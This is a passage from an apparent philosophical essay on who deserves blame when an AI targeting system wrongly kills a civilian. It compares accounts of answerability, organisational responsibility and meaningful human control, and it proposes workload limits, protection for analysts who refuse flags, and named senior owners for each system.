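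Kiener's main objection is that blame requires fault. If the officer took a justified risk with every precaution, he did nothing wrong, and announcing that he is to blame does not make it true. If he was careless, he deserves blame whether or not he announces it. The same reasoning applies to the moral gambit. A person who accepts responsibility for a weapon may well deserve blame for a reckless decision to launch it, but that blame comes from the recklessness, not the acceptance.

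Champagne and Tonkens might appeal to strict liability, under which a court can convict someone without proving fault. Kiener replies that lawmakers mostly reserve it for minor offences that carry little stigma, and killing civilians is not such an offence. He accepts that strict liability would be fairer if officers could freely choose whether to take it on, but then some would refuse and the responsibility gap would remain. Taddeo and Blanchard's proposal avoids this problem by keeping the weapon out of use unless someone accepts responsibility for it. But an army that has paid for the weapon will want somebody to accept responsibility so that it can be used, and a subordinate is the easiest person to persuade.

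Kiener thinks people can instead take on a duty to answer for a harm, even after it has happened. They would then owe the victims an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, continuing concern for their welfare, and steps to prevent a repetition. He compares this to making a promise, which creates a new duty that the recipient can insist on or waive. People harmed by a machine have a similar interest in someone owing them an answer, because otherwise their injury is treated like property damage, as a matter for an insurer. They also gain some control, since they can release the person from the duty.

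Kiener lets only people involved in making or using the system take on this duty, because a stranger who claimed responsibility for the man's death would insult his family. He suggests that a person's answer is worth more the closer they were to the harm and the more important their contribution was. One person may have been closest while another made the more important contribution. The analyst was closest to the strike, but in the three-minute case she could tell the family little except that the system had flagged the man. The official who set the limit was further away but could explain much more.

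This proposal fits the hidden fault case well, because someone can explain what happened without pretending to have done wrong. But it leaves the family dependent on someone volunteering. Volunteering is also risky for the analyst, because people may mistake an apology for a confession. A ministry could exploit this by encouraging her to speak to the family while the officials who chose the system stay silent. Kiener (2025) has since developed the idea of "strict moral answerability" in a book on cases such as a lorry driver who causes a death without being at fault.

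### Moral entanglement and agent-regret

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that the people behind a machine often have reasons to make amends before anyone volunteers to take responsibility. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they did not pour the gravy and may not be to blame. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

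Goetze calls this connection "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of another person, animal or machine begins. Engineers choose a system's training data and decide when its training is finished, and officers and politicians decide where to use it. When the system wrongly kills someone, they all have reasons to apologise, offer compensation where possible, and explain what happened, whether or not they deserve blame. Engineers should also correct the system, or perhaps stop working on weapons.

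Goetze uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought the driver would feel "agent-regret", which a sorrowful bystander would not, because the driver was the one who did it. This feeling can move the driver to try to make amends, and we would think it strange if he felt only what the bystander felt.

In the hidden fault case, the analyst is in the same position as the driver. Her colleagues can truthfully tell her that the death was not her fault, but it still makes sense for her to feel differently about it than they do. That feeling does not prove she was at fault, and neither does the guilt in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues prove fault.

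On Goetze's account, the duty to make amends is stronger when the connection with the harm is more central to a person's identity. An analyst who sees protecting civilians as the point of her work would then owe the family more than a vendor's manager who thinks of the system only as a product. That seems backwards, because the manager may have had far more influence over the system. It would be better to base the strength of the duty on how much each person shaped the outcome and gained from it.

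### Moral injury

Agent-regret can resemble what clinicians call moral injury, which is more severe and lasts longer. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, defined it as a betrayal of what is right, committed by someone in legitimate authority when the stakes are high. Later researchers also applied the term to people who did, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violated their own moral beliefs. A soldier can therefore suffer moral injury without having done anything blameworthy.

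Drone crews seem vulnerable to moral injury because they may watch a person for days, kill him from a safe distance and then see the bodies on their screens. But the most widely cited figures are for post-traumatic stress disorder. In a US Air Force study published in 2014, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that about 4 per cent of drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for the disorder. Someone may feel lasting guilt or shame about a strike without meeting those criteria, so the figure does not show how common moral injury is.

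The analyst's experience also differs from a drone crew's. She may never see the strike or learn who died, which could protect her from distress but also stops her learning from her mistakes. In the three-minute case, both definitions of moral injury could apply. She helped to kill a civilian, and her superiors put her in a position where she could hardly avoid it. Telling her that she is blameless might help with the first injury. The second calls for the ministry to admit what it did, which requires treating the ministry itself as capable of responsibility.

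### Organisations as moral agents

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that an organisation can be a moral agent, able to have duties and deserve blame. It must have a lasting identity beyond that of its members, see itself as a unit, and have procedures for making decisions, reflecting on them and carrying them out. Most states and large companies meet these conditions. An informal coalition does not, so blame for a joint military campaign must go to the states in it.

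Christian List and Philip Pettit set similar conditions in their 2011 book on group agency. A group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand its options and find evidence about them, and has enough control to choose between them. They also showed that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. In an example based on theirs, a board of three officials may adopt the targeting system only if it is accurate enough and analysts have enough time to review its flags. The board votes on each question separately.

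| | Accurate enough? | Enough time for review? | Should the board adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions get a majority, so the board adopts the system, even though two of its three members think it should not. If the system then kills civilians, those two members can each truthfully say they opposed adopting it. But the board as a whole made the decision, and it could have chosen a different way of voting.

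An organisation can also have knowledge that none of its decision-makers has. The people who approved the strike in Minab may not have known about the changes an analyst had recorded in 2019, but the military held that record and could have connected it to its main targeting database. The military therefore meets the knowledge condition for blame more clearly than many of the individuals involved.

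We can hold organisations responsible without having to hold machines responsible. List has compared the two because both can pursue goals without being human. But Erskine argues that an organisation can evaluate and change its own rules, while current AI systems cannot reflect on the aims people gave them and choose to reject those aims. Sparrow thought machines could not be responsible because they could not suffer, but a ministry cannot suffer either. If a ministry can still deserve blame, Sparrow needs another reason to exclude machines, such as the one Erskine gives.

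Taddeo and Blanchard doubt that responsibility should rest with organisations. They point to the Nuremberg judges, who said that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". They also argue that the people who design, build and use an AI weapon are too scattered to share an intention. This is a good objection to treating the vendor, ministry and army as one group, but a weaker objection to holding each organisation responsible for its own decisions.

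### The arms industry

Isaac Taylor considered whether the government, the military or the companies that develop autonomous weapons could be held responsible, and thought the developers were the most promising candidates. An engineer may understand only one component, but the company as a whole may have had control over what the weapon does.

This works well if the vendor hid the system's error rate. It works less well in the three-minute case, because the ministry set the time limit. The vendor might share the blame if it knew about the limit and said nothing, or if it persuaded the ministry that three minutes was enough. In the hidden fault case, neither organisation was careless, so Kiener's objection applies again, and blaming a faultless company is no fairer than blaming a faultless person. Organisational responsibility therefore closes a gap only when the organisation could have acted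 better but none of its members deserves much blame.

### Accountability from behind a veil of ignorance

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, starts with how institutions could assign responsibility fairly, for three reasons. First, no commander can follow a machine's reasoning fast enough to prevent every mistake, so holding an individual fully responsible would be unfair. Second, institutions shape what soldiers can see and do through the training and equipment they provide. Third, some things, such as assuring civilians that soldiers will not abuse their power, need rules and cannot depend on one soldier's good character.

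Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding someone to account. A manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, a commander might lose a promotion, and courts could reserve criminal punishment for others. He uses John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" to decide who should face which consequences, asking what people would choose if they did not know which position they would hold. Someone who knew she would be a defence executive might design a system that protected executives. If she might instead be a young lieutenant deciding whether to use the weapon, she would insist that designers, trainers and politicians also faced consequences. She would not excuse the lieutenant completely, because she might be one of the people who would otherwise answer for the lieutenant's choices.

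This would help the analyst, since nobody who might have to do her job would agree to a three-minute limit that only she had to answer for. Smith also describes a failing that an inquiry into one strike would miss. Defence consultants test tactics in computer simulations, and the results indirectly influence doctrine and what the military buys, but the simulations he saw contained no civilians.

But a person can be fairly assigned responsibility without deserving blame. A careful commander who loses a promotion after an accident may have agreed to that risk as part of the job, but other people will probably conclude that he did something wrong. Smith also asks people to imagine themselves in any position within the defence system, which leaves out the civilian near the target. Someone who might turn out to be that civilian would care more about preventing a mistake than about how the system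 divides the consequences. She would probably demand a longer review and a right for her family to learn what happened.

### Objections to blaming an organisation

Punishing an organisation can hurt people who had nothing to do with the wrong. Erskine accepts that sanctions against a state may harm its citizens, and that disabling an organisation also harms outsiders who depend on it, an effect called "overspill". If the ministry stopped buying from the vendor, the vendor might dismiss programmers who had warned about the error rate. The objection is weaker against compensation, which costs each taxpayer very little, and against an order to give analysts more time for each flag, which punishes nobody. A ministry can also deserve blame even when the only effective punishment would be too harmful to use.

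Individuals may hide behind the organisation, as the Pentagon's response to the Kabul strike suggests: it admitted a mistake in its own name, but no individual faced any consequences. But Erskine holds that individuals remain responsible for their own contributions, and that their responsibility need not shrink because others share it. An official who knew that three minutes was too short deserves blame even if the ministry does too. To stop individuals from hiding, a ministry that accepts responsibility should publish which decisions led to the death and which offices made them. It should not blame "systemic failings" if that conceals a choice somebody made.

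Blaming an organisation may also fail to satisfy people who want a culprit, since a ministry's payment doesn't show remorse and a ministry can't be imprisoned. Danaher's retribution gap may therefore remain, along with the temptation to give the public a person to blame. A detailed explanation and a public apology might reduce that temptation, though no experiment described here has tested this. The apology should come from the minister or the commander, because they can speak for the organisation and change how it works. If the ministry sends the analyst instead, the family will see her as the culprit.

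## When it is fair to blame a supervisor

It is unfair for a ministry to send the analyst to face the dead man's family if she could have done nothing to save him, but less unfair if she ignored clear evidence that he was a civilian. Philosophers have tried to separate such cases by asking how much control people need over a machine before they can be held responsible for what it does. Researchers on human oversight have asked what a supervisor needs to prevent harm.

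### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and many governments adopted it without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They argue that putting a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may control one step but not more important ones, or may misunderstand what the system can do. Their extreme example is someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

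Their definition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea that responsibility depends on a capacity to respond to reasons. Under the first condition, tracking, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the second, tracing, it must always be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

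Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain tracking by asking whether the system would have behaved differently if the reason had been different. Suppose the man phoned many fighters because he repaired their cars. If the software would still flag him and the analyst would still approve the flag, the process as a whole fails to track the difference between a combatant and a mechanic. Her approval helps only if she would have decided differently about an actual combatant.

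The test doesn't specify whose reasons count. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio gave the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A targeting system could similarly follow a commander's instruction to find men in contact with fighters, but not the army's commitment to spare civilians. *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, an article in *AI and Ethics*, also raises the question of whether everyone involved, including the people the system makes decisions about, has the control they need. The man in the analyst's case has no control, so he depends on other people to protect his interests.

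Tracing requires only one suitable person, such as an official who knows the error rate and can suspend the system. A weapon or targeting system could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the analyst herself has hardly any. To judge whether she is to blame, we need conditions that apply to an individual supervisor.

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four such conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They start from the view that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

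First, the supervisor must have causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. She has only a "pseudo-option" if her stop button doesn't work or everyone at her workplace ignores her objections. Second, she needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. Third, she needs self-control, which she may lack if she is exhausted or the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions. A racist who supervises a university's admissions software may have power and knowledge but will use them to make the results worse.

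Causal power and self-control roughly correspond to the control condition for blame, and epistemic access roughly corresponds to the knowledge condition. Sterz and colleagues conclude that a supervisor who has all three is morally responsible, and that an effective supervisor is one who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

A ministry will have trouble both praising its safeguards and excusing its staff when analysts approve an AI system's mistakes. If the analysts could have caught the mistakes, some analysts may deserve blame for missing them. If they had too little time or evidence to do so, they have an excuse, but the ministry should not have told the public that their approval was a safeguard.

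The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much power or knowledge is enough. Their argument is conceptual, so it cannot settle whether three minutes is too short, but it does identify the facts an inquiry should look for.

### When agreement shows little

A supervisor can seem to meet these conditions because designers have made it easy for her to agree. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes an imaginary system that identifies military targets better than people do. In tests, operators keep rejecting correct identifications when the target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading information from the screen, and the operators begin to agree with the system. Their decisions improve, but it is less clear that they control anything.

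A clearer display may help a supervisor judge better, so clearing up a confusing one is not wrong in itself. But if a school bus is really there and the screen no longer shows it, the people who removed that information would share responsibility for the mistake. The supervisor's agreement would also be weak evidence that she had judged the target for herself, because the developers had adjusted the screen until people agreed.

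Davidovic also doubts that a human should approve every target if the weapon works at least as well without that approval. An operator could instead mark out an area and define what the weapon may attack there. Davidovic sees no important moral difference between the two methods if the information is equally good, but it may not be. A description such as "men carrying rocket launchers" may fit somebody the operator didn't expect an hour after writing it, and a person approving each target might notice the mistake.

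*Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) calls for a careful classification of the ways people can control military AI. Davidovic does not reject human judgement, which people can also exercise when they develop and test a system or decide where to use it. It would help to know which kind of control the analyst had. If her job was only to confirm that the software had followed its instructions, we cannot fairly blame her for failing to investigate the man's life.

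### Ignorance that is the supervisor's own fault

An analyst who slept through her training seems responsible for approving a bad flag, even if she lacked the knowledge to recognise it, because she caused her own ignorance. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set, taken literally, would excuse her because she lacked that knowledge. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, holds that ignorance excuses people unless their own actions kept them from being informed.

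Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is at fault for it. In a 1983 article, Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damaged a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He did not know the danger because he had not kept up with his medical journals. He did what he thought best for the baby, so any fault lies in his earlier failure to read them. Philosophers disagree about whether he deserves blame for the injury or only for that failure. If only for the failure, he is no more blameworthy than a colleague who also neglected the journals but happened not to harm a patient.

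The analyst's earlier choices make her responsible for the man's death only if she had a real choice at the time, she could have foreseen that her decision would make her worse at her job, and that decision contributed to his death. Suppose she skipped a session on how the software confuses relatives who share a phone. If it flagged this man because he used his brother's phone, she is partly to blame for missing the mistake. If it flagged him because of a fault the session did not cover, she is to blame for skipping the session but not for his death.

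Blame is harder to judge when the workload is impossible. At 20 seconds a flag, an analyst would review 1,440 flags in an eight-hour shift. If she knows that nobody can check that many properly, and could safely say so, she is at fault for accepting the work without objecting. She is much less at fault if she complained and her commander told her to continue. The commander then knows about the problem too, and has more power to solve it.

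### Orders and impossible conditions

Armies tend to blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill on purpose, or "mad apples", who can no longer make sound decisions under the strain of war. The political scientist Neta Crawford argued that this overlooks rules, training and procedures that make many civilian deaths predictable. Devitt takes these two categories from Crawford and adds "cooked" apples, good soldiers whose superiors put them in situations where they cannot act well, and who then suffer unfair blame or moral injury.

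One of Devitt's examples is the driver in the 2018 Uber crash. The year before, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, which left the driver alone for hundreds of miles with a car that seldom made mistakes. Researchers had known since the 1940s that people's attention fades during such work. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The case against the driver ended in 2023 with a guilty plea to endangerment, although Devitt writes that a judge found the driver solely liable.

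Uber's decision is a good excuse for a driver whose mind wandered, because few people could have stayed alert, but a weaker one for a driver who chose to watch a video. Someone can therefore be "cooked" and still deserve some blame. To judge how much, it helps to compare what they did with what an ordinary, conscientious person could have done in the same job.

Orders can create conditions that excuse a supervisor. Devitt holds that coerced people are not to blame, but most military orders fall short of coercion, and a soldier may obey because she trusts her superiors. If the commander tells the analyst that another team has confirmed the man's identity, she has a reason to believe the flag. If he is lying, she has a good excuse unless she has evidence that he is. An order to work faster gives her no reason to believe the flag, although it may leave her unable to check it.

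Similarly, under the Rome Statute, a soldier accused of a war crime can plead superior orders only if she had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners would be manifestly unlawful, but an order to review flags in 20 seconds probably would not be, because its danger is clear only to someone who knows how often the flags are wrong. The more an order's wrongness depends on facts that only senior people have, the more of the blame belongs to them.

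### Three versions of the analyst's case

The table compares three versions of the case in which the analyst approved the classification of a civilian as a combatant. The entries describe how much blame each party deserves and are not shares of a fixed total.

| Version | Analyst | Commander | Vendor | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds and no independent evidence | Little or none | Most, for setting the pace | Serious if it obscured the error rate, otherwise little | Serious, for approving an untested procedure |
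| An hour, and a warning that she ignored | Most | Little, unless he knew that she ignored warnings | Little, unless most warnings were false | Little |
| A right to refuse, with penalties for using it | Some, depending on how strong her doubts were | Most, for punishing refusals | Little | Serious if it knew about the penalties |

In the first version, the commander has set a pace of 20 seconds per flag, and the ministry has approved it without testing whether anyone can find mistakes at that speed. The analyst sees a name, a photograph and a score. All she has heard about the system's accuracy is the vendor's claim that it classifies 98.9 per cent of people correctly. She can reject the flag, so she has causal power, but nothing on her screen would help her recognise a civilian. She does not deserve blame for failing to recognise one. She would deserve some blame if she signed a statement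 that she had examined the evidence, because she would know that was false.

If she has worked out that fewer than half of the flags are correct, she should refuse to approve anyone without further evidence. If the vendor gave the ministry both error rates and the ministry did not pass them on, the ministry is to blame for her ignorance. If the vendor advertised only the 98.9 per cent figure, it shares that blame.

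In the second version, the analyst has an hour and the original intelligence. She approves the flag without opening a warning on her screen that the man's phone had changed hands the week before. She had the power, time and information to prevent his death, so she deserves most of the blame, though for carelessness and not for knowingly killing a civilian.

The supervisor had an hour to open one warning, so she is hardly excused by the fact that the system had nearly always been right. That record does explain her mistake. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people gradually stop checking a reliable system because nothing bad happens when they don't. She has a better excuse if nearly all the warnings were false. Devitt notes that Uber's test drivers had stopped believing alerts because the alerts were over-sensitive. If the vendor's software produced alerts like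 that, the vendor should share the blame, as should a commander who knew about them and did nothing.

In the third version, the analyst has ten minutes and finds signs that the man is a teacher. The rules allow her to refuse the flag, but her commander compares analysts by how often they agree with the software. He has transferred two who refused too many flags. She approves the flag despite her doubts.

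Sterz and colleagues distinguish a pseudo-option from an option that is real but unattractive. The analyst had a real option, because her refusal would have stopped the strike. The risk of a transfer doesn't justify approving the killing of someone she thinks is probably a civilian. A threat of prison or violence could excuse her. So could weak doubts, if the evidence that the target was a combatant was much stronger. The commander deserves more blame, because he knew that the rules allowed analysts to refuse and he made them afraid to do so. If the ministry knew about the transfers, it can't defend itself by pointing to the rules.

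Suppose instead that the commander would have overruled the analyst if she had refused. Refusing would not have saved the man, so her right to refuse was a pseudo-option. If Frankfurt is right, she could still deserve blame for approving the strike, but an inquiry should not say that a braver analyst would have prevented the death.

### Records of what she saw

Investigators can distinguish these versions only if they know what was on the analyst's screen, how long she had, and what other evidence she could have opened. A record of these things would help show whether she met the knowledge condition. It would clear her in the first version and count against her in the second. For the third, investigators would also need a record of what happened to analysts who refused.

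In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that such records may "merely demonstrate control on paper". Longo reviewed research on drone swarms in disaster response and argues that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to object or interpret events differently. A log that shows a click but not the 20-second limit would have this problem.

Investigators have used recorded data successfully, as in the Vincennes inquiry, but neither such inquiries nor the experiments described here tested whether better records lead people to blame supervisors more fairly.

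### Limits on workload

Limiting the number of flags per shift would mainly improve the supervisor's knowledge and self-control, because she would have time to check each flag and would be less tired. If each flag took half an hour, she could review 16 in an eight-hour shift. The ministry would also have to give her independent evidence to check.

There is good evidence that time pressure and long periods of monitoring make people perform worse, but no published trial has tested a workload limit for targeting analysts. A ministry could run such a trial by adding old files with known answers to the queue and comparing how many mistakes analysts catch at different speeds. It should do this before deciding how many analysts to hire.

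Researchers have tested other ways to improve a supervisor's knowledge. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues as evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors if they encounter such errors in training. They also describe software that lists possible answers and has a chosen probability of including the right one. In some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they chose from such a list. A targeting system could list both "combatant" and "civilian" when the evidence was unclear, so the analyst would know which cases needed more of her time. However, these experiments did not involve targeting, and the calculated probability may be wrong if the enemy changes its behaviour.

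### Protection for refusals

Protecting supervisors who refuse gives them real causal power and removes a motive to approve flags they doubt. The ministry could forbid commanders to rank analysts by how often they agree with the software, and let someone outside the unit review any penalty that follows a refusal. It could also have different people find targets and check them. Sterz and colleagues warn of a conflict when the same person has to use a system's recommendations and protect others from its mistakes. An analyst whose commander wants more targets faces that conflict.

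Sterz and colleagues suggest, though not from experimental results, that people who have to write a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it, particularly if they cannot put their doubts into words. A ministry could avoid this by requiring equally detailed reasons for approvals and refusals. It should still examine patterns of refusals, in case some analysts reject flags at random to protect themselves.

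Devitt suggests interviewing operators before an army starts using a system, asking when they felt free to use their own judgement, able to decide, and responsible for the result. If several analysts said they did not feel free to refuse, the ministry could correct this before anyone died. Their answers should not determine blame after a strike, since people in the drone experiment felt responsible for a crash they could not have prevented. Devitt also proposes adapting a workplace safety scorecard from New South Wales that was based on research and consultation with experts, but reports no trial of either proposal with military supervisors.

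*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, suggests that more satisfying work could encourage supervisors to have the right intentions. Such work might reduce boredom, but it would not protect an analyst from losing her post for rejecting a flag.

### Named senior owners

The tracing condition requires someone who understands the system and can answer for it. A ministry could meet it by publicly naming a senior official as the owner of each targeting system. That official would approve the threshold for a flag, the time allowed for each review and the number of analysts, and could suspend the system.

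Baum and colleagues offer a model for this role in their account of AI agents. The person in charge sets rules and limits before an agent acts, including when it must stop and ask, then inspects what it did and revises the rules. They apply Kiener's idea of answering for harm without fault to this person, because the person had a chance to take precautions. Their main example is an assistant that handles a researcher's email, so applying the idea to lethal force is a large step. But if it were applied, the man's family would not have to wait for someone to volunteer an explanation.

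The ministry would need to write down who does what under the owner. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors a system, who can intervene, and what time and resources they have. They have filled it in for several fields, which shows that organisations can use it but not that it prevents harm. Since 2016, British banks have had to name senior managers who answer for particular areas, but this does not show whether the approach would work for targeting. An owner also needs the authority to stop the system and staff who can explain it. Without these, the owner could do little more than the analyst to prevent the next mistake.
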